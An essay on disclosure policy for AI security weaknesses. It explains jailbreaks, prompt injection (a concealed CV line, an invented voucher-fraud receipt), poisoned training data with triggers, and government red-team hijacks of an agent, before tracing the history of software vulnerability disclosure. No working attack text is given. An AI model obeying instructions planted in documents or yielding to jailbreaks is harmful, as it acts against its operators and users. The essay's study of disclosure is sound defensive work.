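# Publishing or restricting knowledge of AI security weaknesses

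## What can be published about a weakness in an AI system

An AI system that answers questions, writes code or handles customer mail has two parts, a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google adjusts these weights using a large amount of text, a process called training, until the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The software takes in the user's question, fetches documents and keeps each customer's data separate from other customers' data. In systems called agents, it also turns the model's output into actions such as sending a message. Developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. For example, they train the model to refuse such requests, and they run filters on its inputs and outputs.

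A weakness is any property of the model or its software that lets someone make the system do what its makers or users meant to prevent. Academics, customers, hobbyists and criminals all find weaknesses, and they can publish them, tell only the developer, or share them only within a small group. People in computer security have argued over that choice for about forty years, and people now argue over it in AI too. The debate is easily confused because "publishing a weakness" can mean anything from printing a leaflet for office managers to releasing a program that carries out attacks.

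### Software flaws, model weaknesses and capable models

A software flaw is a mistake in ordinary program code that an attacker can use and a patch (a change to the code) can remove. AI products have many such flaws. MITRE, the American non-profit that keeps the standard catalogues in this field, publishes a list called *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. As of April 2026 it has 17 entries, and only four are specific to AI. The other 13 occur in all kinds of software, such as a missing check on whether a user may perform an action. MITRE adds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from common mistakes like these.

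Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used an automated classifier to sort about 128,000 entries in CVE, the public register of software flaws. About 1.57% related to AI, and roughly two-thirds of those concerned traditional flaws. Because the register was set up for software flaws, that share is weak evidence of how common other AI weaknesses are.

A weakness of the model itself has no faulty line of code behind it. Data shape a model, where a programmer's logic shapes a conventional program, and so, as Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, pointed out, there is rarely a single local error to correct. Three forms come up again and again:

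- A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request.
- Hidden instructions, or prompt injection, are text in a document or web page that the model treats as an order. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the case of a recruiter's system that approves a candidate because of a line concealed in the CV. The model receives the recruiter's orders and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next; nothing inside it marks where the orders end.
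- Tampered training data leave a model that behaves normally until some trigger appears, such as an image classifier that mislabels any picture with a certain mark in it.

Not everyone accepts that weaknesses in AI models are vulnerabilities. The chip and software company NVIDIA argues in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* that a model which yields to a jailbreak is applying its weights as trained, that every model is susceptible, and that an entry in the CVE register helps only when it points to something discrete and fixable. The one borderline case it allows is deliberately poisoned training data. Minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the register, record a working group's similar view that most issues arise in applications and few in models. NVIDIA sells and publishes models, so it has some interest in the answer, but its point about fixability is fair. The opposing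 argument is based on outcomes, since it hardly matters to a customer whose data has leaked whether a database or a language model failed.

How a weakness is labelled determines who will accept a report of it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examines the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and finds that 36% had no reporting channel and only 18% mentioned AI risks. Where policies took a position, they accepted 91% of issues defined by ordinary security goals, such as one customer reaching another's data, compared with 71% for prompt injection and 27% for jailbreaks. The jailbreak figure is rough, since it reflects three acceptances out of eleven mentions, but the order is clear enough. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have to post it on social media or tell no one, even though there is usually somewhere to report a software flaw.

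Real attacks also combine ordinary software flaws with weaknesses in the model. *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) describes how an ordinary flaw can open the way to an attack on the model, and how a weakness in the model can make an ordinary break-in worse. CAISI, the American government's testing centre for AI, found such a combination in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the testers combined traditional flaws with a hijack of the agent in an attack that succeeded about half the time and, under certain conditions, gave remote control of a user's session. They reported the problem privately, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day.

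Developers can also publish or withhold a model that is good at finding weaknesses. Such a model can help whoever holds it find many weaknesses, whereas a report of a weakness describes only one. A developer can let anyone download the weights (an open-weight model), sell access over the internet, or hold the model back and give it to chosen defenders first, as in Project Glasswing, the subject of *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). When CAISI tested the cyber skills of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) noted that anyone can retrain a copy of an open-weight model and nobody controls the copies.

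### How much detail

The disclosure guide from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has brokered reports of software flaws since 1988, divides the decision into three questions: how much information to release, to whom, and when (*Why Coordinate*). The amount of information can be divided into at least five levels, as a small invented case shows.

Suppose a shop's AI customer-service assistant reads the receipts that customers attach and can issue vouchers. A dishonest customer can word a document so that the assistant mistakes part of it for an instruction from the shop and issues a voucher the customer isn't owed.

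1. A general warning: documents can mislead assistants of this sort, so have a person approve the vouchers. The shop's manager can act on this the same afternoon, and a regulator can put it into guidance. The cheat learns only that some trick exists.
2. A description of the class of weakness: the model cannot reliably tell the shop's orders from the customer's text. Programmers at every firm with a similar assistant gain most here, because they can redesign. David C passes on one rule for doing so, that a model processing an outsider's text should have no more privileges than the outsider. The cheat now knows where to start experimenting.
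3. A reproducible finding, which names the product and version and gives evidence that others can check. The report form that Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose asks for the system, the time, a description, the way to reproduce the result and the policy it violates, along with how often the bad output appears. The assistant's maker gains most, since it can locate the trouble and later test a repair. The cheat gets a confirmed target and a good part of the method.
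4. A working exploit, which here is the very document that yields the voucher. A tester at the shop can attach it to a message and see within a minute whether the shop's own set-up gives way. The cheat can do the same and no longer has to understand anything.
5. A ready-made tool that writes such documents for any shop and keeps trying until one works. A small firm without a security specialist can now test itself. One cheat can now try a thousand shops.

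Software security has an official scale for the upper part of this ladder. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* describes an older and a newer version. The older version's levels are "unproven", a proof of concept that a skilled attacker would still have to adapt, functional code that works in most situations, and reliable, easy-to-use automated tools. The newer version has three levels: unreported, proof-of-concept and attacked. A flaw counts as "attacked" once a toolkit for it exists, even if nobody has reported an attack.

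The top level of the older scale also includes flaws that a person can trigger by hand, without code, using widely available details. Many jailbreaks would fit that description. They are text that anyone can type, so exact instructions for reproducing one are already the exploit, and there is almost no difference between the third and fourth steps.

Lohn and Hoffman thought in 2022 that this mattered less for machine learning than for other software, because attacks on machine learning were brittle and often failed outside the laboratory. Their examples came largely from image recognition, such as a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it, where a single badly shaded frame could reveal the launcher. That argument is hard to apply to today's chat models. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that research by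 one of them had found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Lohn and Hoffman's other point holds up better. Firms adapt models to their own use, so a defender often cannot tell from a version number whether a weakness applies and may need a working example to find out.

Someone who finds a weakness can share more detail with some people than with others. Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reserves the right in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) to tell the affected developer more than it tells the public. It may also withhold some attack texts so that it can later test whether a fix covers the whole problem or only the published examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed delay, but would keep full prompts and harmful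 outputs confidential.

### The defenders and what they already know

For ordinary software, CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* lists only a few roles: finder, reporter, vendor, sometimes a coordinator and a deployer, and the public. In AI, several parties share the vendor's role. In the shop's case, one company trained the model, another built the assistant, volunteers may maintain the code that connects them, and the shop runs the resulting system.

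Model developers know the most about their own models because they see how people use them, employ testers and receive findings from outsiders. Governments also help them find weaknesses. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Burges Salmon, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in one such exercise on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, in which it had access that no outsider gets, including a view of the safety monitor's reasoning.

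A weakness in one model often exists in others, but their developers may not know about it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that recipients of reports do not pass them on by default. The finder has to write to each company separately, and many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which channels existed. Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) also limit sharing by forbidding researchers to reveal what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that the NDAs attached to most jailbreak reporting programmes keep findings from governments and rival developers indefinitely.

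Firms that build on models know their own customers and data, but they did not train the model, and nobody is obliged to tell them what its developer has learned. They may also misunderstand prompt injection. David C has noticed that security professionals with long experience of websites assume it is similar to an older database attack that programmers learned to block completely. He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so a firm that waits for one leaves its system exposed.

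Open-source maintainers look after code or models that anyone may copy. They often work in public, where a repair can reveal the flaw, and they have no list of everyone who runs a copy. Someone who downloaded an open-weight model last year may not hear of a weakness found this year, let alone install a corrected version.

Users decide what to entrust to a system, but they generally know the least about its weaknesses. Lohn and Hoffman wanted disclosure to shift towards users because, when a vendor cannot repair a weakness, users make the remaining choices, such as whether to leave face recognition switched on.

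Regulators' knowledge is uneven. AISI and CAISI have considerable access to the leading models, through arrangements that are voluntary in AISI's case. Other authorities depend on incident reports, which the EU's AI Act is beginning to require. Longpre and colleagues define an incident as an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so reports of incidents in this sense leave out weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

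All of these groups can receive at least the general warning. AISI has announced that every system it tested remained open to some form of bypass, as UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported. What the groups know starts to differ at the second step, and the differences grow from there.

### Teaching and research

Security education teaches what specialists already know. It includes lists of common weaknesses, courses, and exercises in which students attack a practice system. MITRE names educators and customers among the readers of its list of AI weaknesses, and suggests that customers use it to ask their software teams for minimum standards. Most teaching stays within the first two steps of detail, though an exercise may include a working exploit against a practice system.

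Open research contributes new findings with evidence that others can check. It usually has to reach the third step, because readers who cannot reproduce a result have only the researcher's word for it.

Teaching a known weakness and publishing a new one carry different risks. A well-read attacker learns nothing from a course on prompt injection, though the course may introduce the attack to people who would never have read the papers. A well-read attacker can learn something from a new paper too. What counts as new changes over time. Researchers coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, and it now heads the list of risks for language-model applications kept by OWASP, a non-profit whose lists many programmers learn from. David C writes that many, but not all, developer courses on AI cover it.

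### Three positions

Supporters of open teaching and publication argue that there are many defenders, mostly uninformed, who cannot guard against weaknesses they have not been shown, and that serious attackers will find those weaknesses anyway. Supporters of restriction argue that some findings, and some models, help attackers more than defenders, especially when no fix exists, and should be shared only with a few trusted people. Supporters of coordinated disclosure, formerly called responsible disclosure, say that whoever finds a weakness should tell the developer first, and the public after it is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

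Few people hold any of these views in its pure form, and Transluce's policy combines all three. Transluce generally tells the developer first about severe security problems that have a feasible fix, which it says include universal jailbreaks, and publishes within 60 days. It decides case by case how to handle behavioural faults, such as flattery or manipulation, and may publish them without notice, since public knowledge can help people choose a safer product. It may completely withhold details that would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, especially when they concern open-weight models that nobody can feasibly patch.

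## How computer security settled its rules for publishing flaws

Locksmiths argued about whether to publish flaws long before computers existed. In 1851 an American, Alfred Charles Hobbs, came to the Great Exhibition in London for the lockmakers Day & Newell and declared that English locks were easy to pick. On 22 July he opened a Chubb lock on a strong-room door in Westminster in 25 minutes, in front of eleven witnesses. He then spent 51 hours over sixteen days on a padlock that the firm of Bramah had displayed in its Piccadilly window for decades, offering 200 guineas to anyone who could open it. Three arbitrators ruled that he had picked it fairly, and Bramah paid under protest.

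In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which Charles Tomlinson edited in 1853, Hobbs and Dodd called it a fallacy to think, as some people did, that openly discussing the flaws in locks would instruct thieves. "Rogues are very keen in their profession", they wrote, and know more about it than any book could teach them, so silence mainly keeps the honest owners of bad locks ignorant. They compared such discussion to an exposure of how dealers adulterated London milk, which informed customers about tricks the milkmen already knew. They also described a case in which publicity led to a fix. Years earlier, someone had advertised a service picking Bramah locks for people who had lost their keys, and within days or weeks one of the firm's employees had altered the design.

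The safe-maker George Price complained in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* that an explanation of the picking method had been in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for nearly twenty years, and that fortunately very few people knew it until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it". This is a fair point against the other treatise, because a method can be in print for two decades without most burglars hearing of it, and a famous demonstration can then make it widely known within a week.

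Everyone in the quarrel had a stake in it. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, shows that lock-picking contests were largely a form of marketing, because buyers could not tell which lock was safer by looking at it. Hobbs was selling American locks. When Chubb's foreman picked one of them in 1854, Hobbs replied that it was a cheap model and that he had already made the fault public himself. Churchill finds that the contests improved locks less than people had hoped, partly because burglars could use a crowbar instead of picking the lock.

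### CERT/CC and Bugtraq

In November 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled thousands of computers on the early internet. DARPA, the American defence research agency, responded by funding CERT/CC, which gave people who found software flaws a single office to report them to. According to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the vendor, and published the details and the fix once the fix was available.

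Vendors had no deadline, so they could avoid publication by never producing a fix. Schneier says many flaws stayed open for years as a result, and that some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who spoke up. He was a partisan in the dispute, but the incentive he describes makes sense. A repair takes programmers' time, while a flaw that customers don't know about costs the vendor nothing until somebody exploits it.

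Much of the harm fell on system administrators, who kept the machines at companies and universities running. They depended on CERT/CC's advisories. IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes* reports that these covered only flaws the centre considered particularly serious. Goerzen and Coleman's *From subversives to CEOs* recounts that the advisories were also vague, because staff sometimes removed information before sending them out. An administrator could read one and still be unable to test whether their own machines had the flaw, while intruders who traded methods among themselves could.

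On 5 November 1993 Scott Chasin opened Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could post a security flaw and discuss how to deal with it. His welcome message said that the list was for recognising and preventing security holes, not for breaking into systems. People with NASA and MITRE addresses posted alongside hackers who used pseudonyms. The list was unmoderated at first, but Chasin introduced moderation in June 1995 because there were so many useless messages. Moderation later also helped keep out stolen credit card numbers and attack code with hidden malicious functions.

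Bugtraq became the centre of a movement for full disclosure, which meant publishing a flaw and its technical details without waiting for the vendor. But in practice the list encouraged people to tell the vendor before they posted, according to Rauch in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*, and many held back details until the vendor had had a chance to act. Posts often included an exploit, but more often they included a home-made fix or a workaround.

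In 1999, Jeremy Rauch, who helped found the company that ran Bugtraq, raised two objections to handling flaws quietly. First, the person who reports a flaw may not be the first to find it, since exploits had often circulated for months or years before anyone told the vendor. Second, exploits tended to surface between the private report and the patch, either through a leak or because someone else had found the same flaw. If he was right, administrators were better off knowing about an unpatched flaw, because they could at least turn off the affected software.

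He admitted that publication gave dangerous code to careless people, and that in some cases fewer machines might have been harmed if the flaw had not been published. To reassure readers, he cited a recently published flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server, which had left millions of machines vulnerable although attackers had hit relatively few. This was a weak basis for confidence, and within two years worms were attacking the same product.

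### A 45-day limit

Vendors argued that open discussion gave attackers new methods, and that nobody should publish a flaw until a patch was available. They also often denied that flaws were real. In 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, which Microsoft was selling as a more secure alternative to the older Unix systems. Most security people thought the tool exploited a flaw, but Microsoft said that it was "not a security flaw" and that customers should protect their administrator accounts. L0pht, a Boston hacking group, mocked this kind of answer by describing itself on its website as "making the theoretical practical since 1992".

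Denials like these explain why people published attack code and not just descriptions. Elias Levy, who moderated Bugtraq, said in *CERT to disclose software flaws* (Lemos, 2000) that code is often the clearest explanation of a problem, and that some vendors would not start on a repair until somebody proved that an attack was possible. But vendors could fairly complain about people like Georgi Guninski, a Bulgarian researcher who had recently given Microsoft 24 hours' notice before announcing a flaw in Internet Explorer.

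In October 2000, CERT/CC changed its position and promised to make every reported flaw public 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). The centre would forward the report to the vendor, negotiate another date where necessary, and credit the finder. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the repair meant changing a shared technical standard or a core part of an operating system. If a vendor disputed the centre's assessment, the centre would publish the vendor's objections too.

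CERT/CC explained its choice of 45 days in the questions and answers attached to the policy. That deadline was already hard for a large organisation to meet, and CERT/CC did not think a shorter one would help. Waiting indefinitely also caused problems, because researchers who saw no prospect of responsible publication felt they had to publish on their own to make the vendor act. CERT/CC still refused to distribute exploits because, in its experience, few people benefited from having them compared with the number harmed by their misuse.

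Shawn Hernan announced the change on Bugtraq six days before it took effect, in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2000). His colleague Cory Cohen called it a "middle-of-the-road decision" in an interview with Luening (2000) for *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, and Levy welcomed it as a step in the right direction. The centre had accepted the point Bugtraq's supporters cared about most, that vendors should not be able to delay publication for ever, but rejected their practice of publishing attack code.

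### Script kiddies

Three months before CERT/CC's change, Marcus Ranum, who had founded a company that made software for detecting intruders, spoke at Black Hat, a conference full of people who published flaws. He said full disclosure was creating "armies and armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools that others have written and need not understand them. He told his listeners to keep flaws secret and stop building the tools, and he compared the toolmakers to weapons dealers.

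According to Heiser's *Full Disclosure?* (2001), Ranum also claimed that people hunted for many flaws purely to have something to disclose. Heiser agreed, and added that the division of labour had changed. In the past, a few gurus had found flaws, a larger group of programmers had turned them into tools, and a crowd of imitators had used the tools. Now security professionals who wanted attention were increasingly doing the first two jobs themselves, and so supplying the imitators with tools.

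Weld Pond, a L0pht researcher, replied that without full disclosure, worse attackers would replace the script kiddies, ones who could find flaws themselves or buy them. This didn't address Ranum's complaint that publication added thousands of unskilled attackers, since skilled ones would exist either way. Pond needed to show that secrecy would help skilled attackers more than it hindered unskilled ones, and nobody had figures for that.

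### The worms of 2001

Five worms (Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda) spread within about a year. In October 2001 Scott Culp, the manager of Microsoft's Security Response Center, put the damage at billions of dollars and blamed the security community for helping the people who wrote them. His essay, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001), used "information anarchy" to mean deliberately publishing step-by-step instructions for using a flaw, regardless of what people might do with them. Culp wanted researchers to tell the vendor about a flaw and work with it on a patch, and then announce which products had the flaw, how much damage it could do and how to protect them.

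His best evidence was that the worms used the published techniques, and in some cases the same file names and identical code. He also disputed that publishing details helps administrators or spurs people into action. The remedy is nearly always to install a patch, he argued, and administrators can do that without knowing how the flaw works, just as a person can take an aspirin without knowing how to cause a headache. Patches for these flaws had existed before the worms appeared, sometimes for as much as a year, and few people had installed them.

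That last fact weakens both sides' arguments. Publicity was supposed to make vendors repair their products and make customers protect themselves, but customers had not installed the repairs that vendors produced. Yet waiting for a patch before publishing, which Culp also recommended, would not by itself have protected anyone who ignored patches for a year. His case depended on the narrower point that worm-writers copied published code. He thought writing worms would at least be harder without that code, though he conceded that some worm-writers were quite smart and that worms would continue.

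Schneier based his reply in November on an imagined graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is low while nobody knows of the flaw, rises as word spreads, and jumps when someone writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit it. It falls after a patch, but never to zero, because many machines go unpatched. He called the area under the line the window of exposure, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. Secrecy is meant to do this by keeping the danger low, and publication by shortening the time it lasts.

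Whether publishing a flaw reduces break-ins depends on how quickly vendors fix it and owners install the patch. Suppose, hypothetically, that a secret flaw leads to two break-ins a week and the vendor, under no pressure, takes 100 weeks to fix it, for a total of 200 break-ins. Publication raises the rate to twenty a week, but the vendor hurries and everyone has the patch after five weeks, so the total is 100. If owners instead take 25 weeks to install the patch, publication leads to 500 break-ins, and secrecy would have been better. Schneier thought vendors' response to publicity mattered most, while Culp pointed to customers who did not install patches.

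Schneier pointed to the previous eight years or so, in which he argued the industry had gone from ignoring flaws to fixing them as fast as it could, and far fewer attacks were arriving without warning. Vague announcements would not have achieved this, because a vendor could dismiss a flaw as unreal or theoretical until someone produced working code. Such code also let outsiders check whether a patch worked. Culp had compared people who publish flaws to people who shout "fire" in a crowded cinema, and Schneier replied that this fire was real.

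Chris Davies (2001), in *Keeping Security Issues in the Open*, added a customer's argument. Culp had assumed that administrators could only patch, but Davies argued that they could also switch to a safer product, and needed to know how products compared to do so. Eric Raymond (2001), in *If you can't stand the heat*, blamed the worms on Microsoft's own engineering. Levy, quoted by Smith on Linux.com, replied that Culp seemed happier with an "information dictatorship" or an "information oligarchy". The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001) reported that large companies and security vendors liked Culp's proposal, but that it was "panned by nearly everyone else".

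Schneier and Culp held fairly similar views despite the heated debate. Schneier also wanted to give vendors advance notice, and he thought that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He admitted that the line was hard to draw, since L0pht's password-breaking program had started as a hacker's tool and was now sold to network administrators. They disagreed mainly over who should control the publication date. Schneier wanted researchers to promise to publish within a few weeks and keep that promise. Culp set no deadline for vendors, and he warned that if openness kept leading to attacks, they would "find other ways to protect their customers".

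### From "responsible" to "coordinated"

People on Culp's side called their approach "responsible disclosure". The name favored their position because it made anyone who published without the vendor's agreement irresponsible by definition, even if the vendor had ignored them for months. It also left out the vendor's responsibilities.

The word "responsible" caused trouble again in June 2010, when a Google engineer published a flaw in Windows XP and Windows Server 2003. Prince (2010), in *Responsible Disclosure Remains in Murky Waters*, noted that companies had tended to respond faster under the threat of public scrutiny. The following month, Microsoft replaced "responsible" with "coordinated". The new term means that the parties agree on who learns what and when, and it doesn't imply who is to blame if they fail to agree.

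CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* uses "coordinated" in the same practical sense, and notes that different parties will disagree about what to do with a flaw and whom to tell. A researcher can publish an unpatched flaw after a deadline and still have followed the process. That was much harder to argue when the practice was called "responsible disclosure".

### How publishing became a career

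Ranum and Heiser complained that people published flaws to make a name for themselves. *Wearing Many Hats*, a history by Goerzen and Coleman based on archives and dozens of interviews, largely confirms this but presents it as one of the ways the field gained its experts. In the early 1990s the public tended to think of hackers as criminals, and people who had learned to break into systems had few respectable ways to prove it. A Bugtraq post was one of them, because strangers at universities and companies could test it and judge the author's skill without asking about a degree or an employer.

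The list also gave posters from the underground, universities and computer departments a better job title, "security researchers". Some began to sign with their real names so that employers could find their work. Hackers classed themselves as white, grey or black hats according to how willing they were to work within the law, and white hats could now earn a living by breaking into systems.

Publicity mattered as much as skill in the long campaign that hackers ran against Microsoft from the mid-1990s, on mailing lists and then at conferences. In July 1997 Microsoft employees met three of the loudest critics in Las Vegas. One called the meeting a good first effort, while another, L0pht's Peiter Zatko, nearly walked out. A group called the Cult of the Dead Cow later released a tool that made it easy to take control of other people's Windows machines, and made sure the press noticed.

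In 2002 Bill Gates declared security Microsoft's highest priority, and the company began hiring from the hacker scene. One recruit, Window Snyder, had worked for @stake, the security firm that absorbed L0pht. She started a conference where hackers spoke to Microsoft staff. A L0pht member described the company's new policy to Goerzen and Coleman as "If you can't beat them, hire them". Other hackers went to government agencies, which took more interest in security after the attacks of September 2001.

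Interviews with participants may well flatter them, and people whose careers failed are harder to find. But Shostack + Friends Blog's *Wearing Many Hats*, written by someone who was present for much of the period, says the two historians have captured it well. If so, openness trained defenders and showed employers who they were, a benefit that Schneier's graph leaves out. It also gave those defenders a personal stake in publishing, which is a good reason to read their arguments for it with some care.

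### Paying for reports

Goerzen and Coleman trace the first bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, partly to the pressure of full disclosure, because companies wanted to learn of problems before the public did. Netscape, which made an early web browser, started a well-known bounty programme in 1995. Most vendors still paid nothing, and in 2009 several prominent researchers campaigned under the slogan "No more free bugs". By then people could be paid for finding flaws, and those who reported them for free were doing unpaid testing for software companies.

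Platforms then began to connect researchers with the firms that needed them. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told Open Source Security (2026) that his company had pioneered this idea, though it had not invented bounties or disclosure programmes. In a bounty programme, the firm lists the products that outsiders may test, someone checks each report, and the firm pays more for more serious flaws. Researchers usually also get permission to test, which matters because they faced legal threats in the 1990s.

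In return for paying finders, the firm usually gets control over publication. Many bug bounty programmes forbid finders to publish without the firm's consent, and invitation-only programmes often require an NDA. This partly restores the arrangement that CERT/CC abandoned in 2000, except that the finder is now paid to stay silent. The restriction does little harm if the firm fixes the flaw promptly, but if the firm decides the flaw isn't worth fixing, a finder under an NDA can't warn its customers or set a deadline for publication. The finder also can't show the work to an employer, though platforms partly make up for this by ranking finders publicly.

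Bramah's 200 guineas had been a similar reward, but the firm had paid for the lock to be opened without requiring an explanation of the method. Nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and Bramah complained that it still could not open the lock itself. It put an improved lock in the window and offered another 200 guineas, this time to see how the picking was done. Modern bounties avoid this mistake by paying for a report of the flaw.

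### What the rules left open

Computer security still follows the same basic sequence of telling the vendor, allowing a limited time, and then telling the public. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets the limit at 45 days, in wording that dates from 2000, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, later chose 90 days. The sequence did not settle every dispute about conduct. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* records that in September 2015 its publisher, the American government agency NTIA, brought companies, officials and civil society together to examine how people disclosed and handled flaws.

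People still disagreed about whether to publish attack code. Nobody prominent defended giving ready-made tools to teenagers, but Schneier and Levy thought demonstrations were often necessary, while CERT/CC refused to distribute them. People also disagreed about whether to warn select groups early. In 2001 CERT/CC gave vendors 45 days before publishing a flaw but told paying subscribers immediately, and Schneier objected that having a special group of insiders created its own problems.

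The rules also worked least well for flaws that nobody could fix quickly. A deadline pressures a vendor to hurry, which does little good when a quick fix is impossible. CERT/CC allowed extra time in such cases. Schneier, whose position had always assumed that somebody could write a patch, went further and opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when a repair was difficult and an attack would cause serious harm.

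Schneier was sure that full disclosure helped much more than it hurt, and Culp was just as sure that it armed criminals, but neither had counted attacks with and without publication. Heiser had noticed this lack of evidence in January 2001, before the worms. He suspected that total openness and total secrecy were both very costly and that the best policy lay somewhere between them, and he complained that neither side had asked an economist to find out where.

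## The case for teaching and publishing openly

Supporters of openness usually give several reasons at once. It helps to consider them separately because each depends on a different fact about attackers, defenders or developers, so a reason that holds for one weakness may fail for another.

### Attackers can find out anyway

Hobbs's claim that rogues already know their trade has reappeared in AI research almost unchanged. The thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks that researchers use to compare attacks and defences. The researchers who released it justified doing so partly by arguing that the code for most jailbreaking attacks was already public, so malicious users would get nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

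On this view, publication does harm only through people who learn something they would not otherwise have learned. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, a draft for the internet's technical standards body, Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued that attackers are likely to be ahead of defenders because parts of the hacker subculture give people status for sharing flaws and attack code, which spreads the knowledge fast. Security professionals who keep a flaw to themselves give other defenders no chance to work on it.

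But publicizing a weakness can help attackers even if it is already public, as George Price complained when Hobbs made an old method of picking locks famous. A lazy attacker will probably use a public jailbreak from a tested collection, but not one that has to be pieced together from several papers. The "already public" argument is therefore strongest for general warnings and descriptions of a class of weakness, and weakest for ready-made tools. It also fails when finding the weakness took unusual skill or access. For example, AISI's testers could see the reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor, so few attackers could repeat their search.

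### Too many defenders to tell in private

Someone who finds a flaw in one company's program knows whom to tell. But hundreds of other firms may run assistants with the same weakness as the shop's voucher assistant, built on different models, and nobody has a list of them. The finder could try to warn them all privately, but a secret shared among hundreds of firms is likely to leak, and the firms the finder missed would then be the least prepared.

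Teaching and research papers that describe attacks can also reach people who will build such assistants next year, which private warnings can't. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what AI can learn from computer security's long experience with openness. In the full version of the paper, they argue that a good attack paper helps people besides the maker of the flawed system, because other designers learn what to avoid. They add that the weakness is in the system and exists whether or not anyone writes about it.

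Most users will never read papers on AI security weaknesses, but they may still benefit from them. Hall and colleagues point out that everyone with a computer relies on protections that specialists have built into hardware and networks, usually without knowing they exist. If the same holds for AI, a course that reaches only programmers can also protect their customers.

This argument assumes that defenders can act on what they learn. The shop's manager can have a person approve each voucher. But if only the developer can change the model, a firm that learns its chatbot can be jailbroken may only be able to switch the chatbot off. And when only three or four developers can act, the finder can email them, so the argument gives no reason to tell anyone else.

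### Developers repair what is public

Schneier's claim that vendors hurry to fix a flaw once customers can see it is central to the case for openness. Bellovin and Bush add that hiding a flaw makes a repair less likely. Their example is a weakness in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to turn internet names into addresses. Bell Labs dates Bellovin's paper on it, *Using The Domain Name System For System Break-Ins*, to 1991, but he did not publish it until June 1995. Bellovin and Bush cite this as an extreme case of attackers knowing about a problem long before most defenders did, and they think the silence probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection for the directory.

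Researchers at Purdue University had a similar experience. In 1992, they sent a student's thesis on related weaknesses to CERT/CC, the computer makers Sun and DEC, and several other response teams, then held back publication for a year so that people could fix the code. One of the researchers, Spafford, complained on Bugtraq in 1997 that he was still seeing the problem five years after the first reports.

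These cases show that private reports sometimes achieve little, but they are weaker evidence that publicity works. The Purdue group had released a technical report by 1994, and the problem lasted at least three more years. Bellovin's private reports had led programmers at Berkeley to add one defence. Neither publicity nor CERT/CC's deadline can speed up a repair that nobody knows how to make.

The thesis on robust deep learning suggests that public examples of jailbreaks can help developers fix models. They can train a model to resist a collection of known jailbreaks, and sharing the collection makes defences easier to compare. The training works only as far as it carries over to jailbreaks outside the collection.

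### One firm's finding usually applies to its competitors

AI developers use similar methods, so they tend to make similar mistakes. Writing as head of security at Google Cloud, Venables (2024) argued in *AI vendors should share vulnerability research. Here’s why* that a company that fixes a weakness without disclosing it leaves the same weakness open on other companies' platforms.

Venables gave the example of Vertex AI, the service Google's customers use to build and adapt AI models. A Google research team found previously unknown vulnerabilities in the service and fixed them. The team then found similar vulnerabilities in another large cloud provider's system for adapting models and reported them through that provider's usual channel. Google later published a detailed account of the research. Venables wanted such disclosure to become normal, so that companies could discuss their weaknesses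 without fear of reprisal, and he thought that stigmatising these discoveries would only help attackers.

Google sells cloud services and has an interest in the story Venables told on its blog, which presents Google as a careful firm whose rival had the same problem. A company also risks fairly little by describing a flaw it has already fixed. But Google's interest doesn't make the technical point wrong, and the team found the flaws on both platforms, which is some evidence for it.

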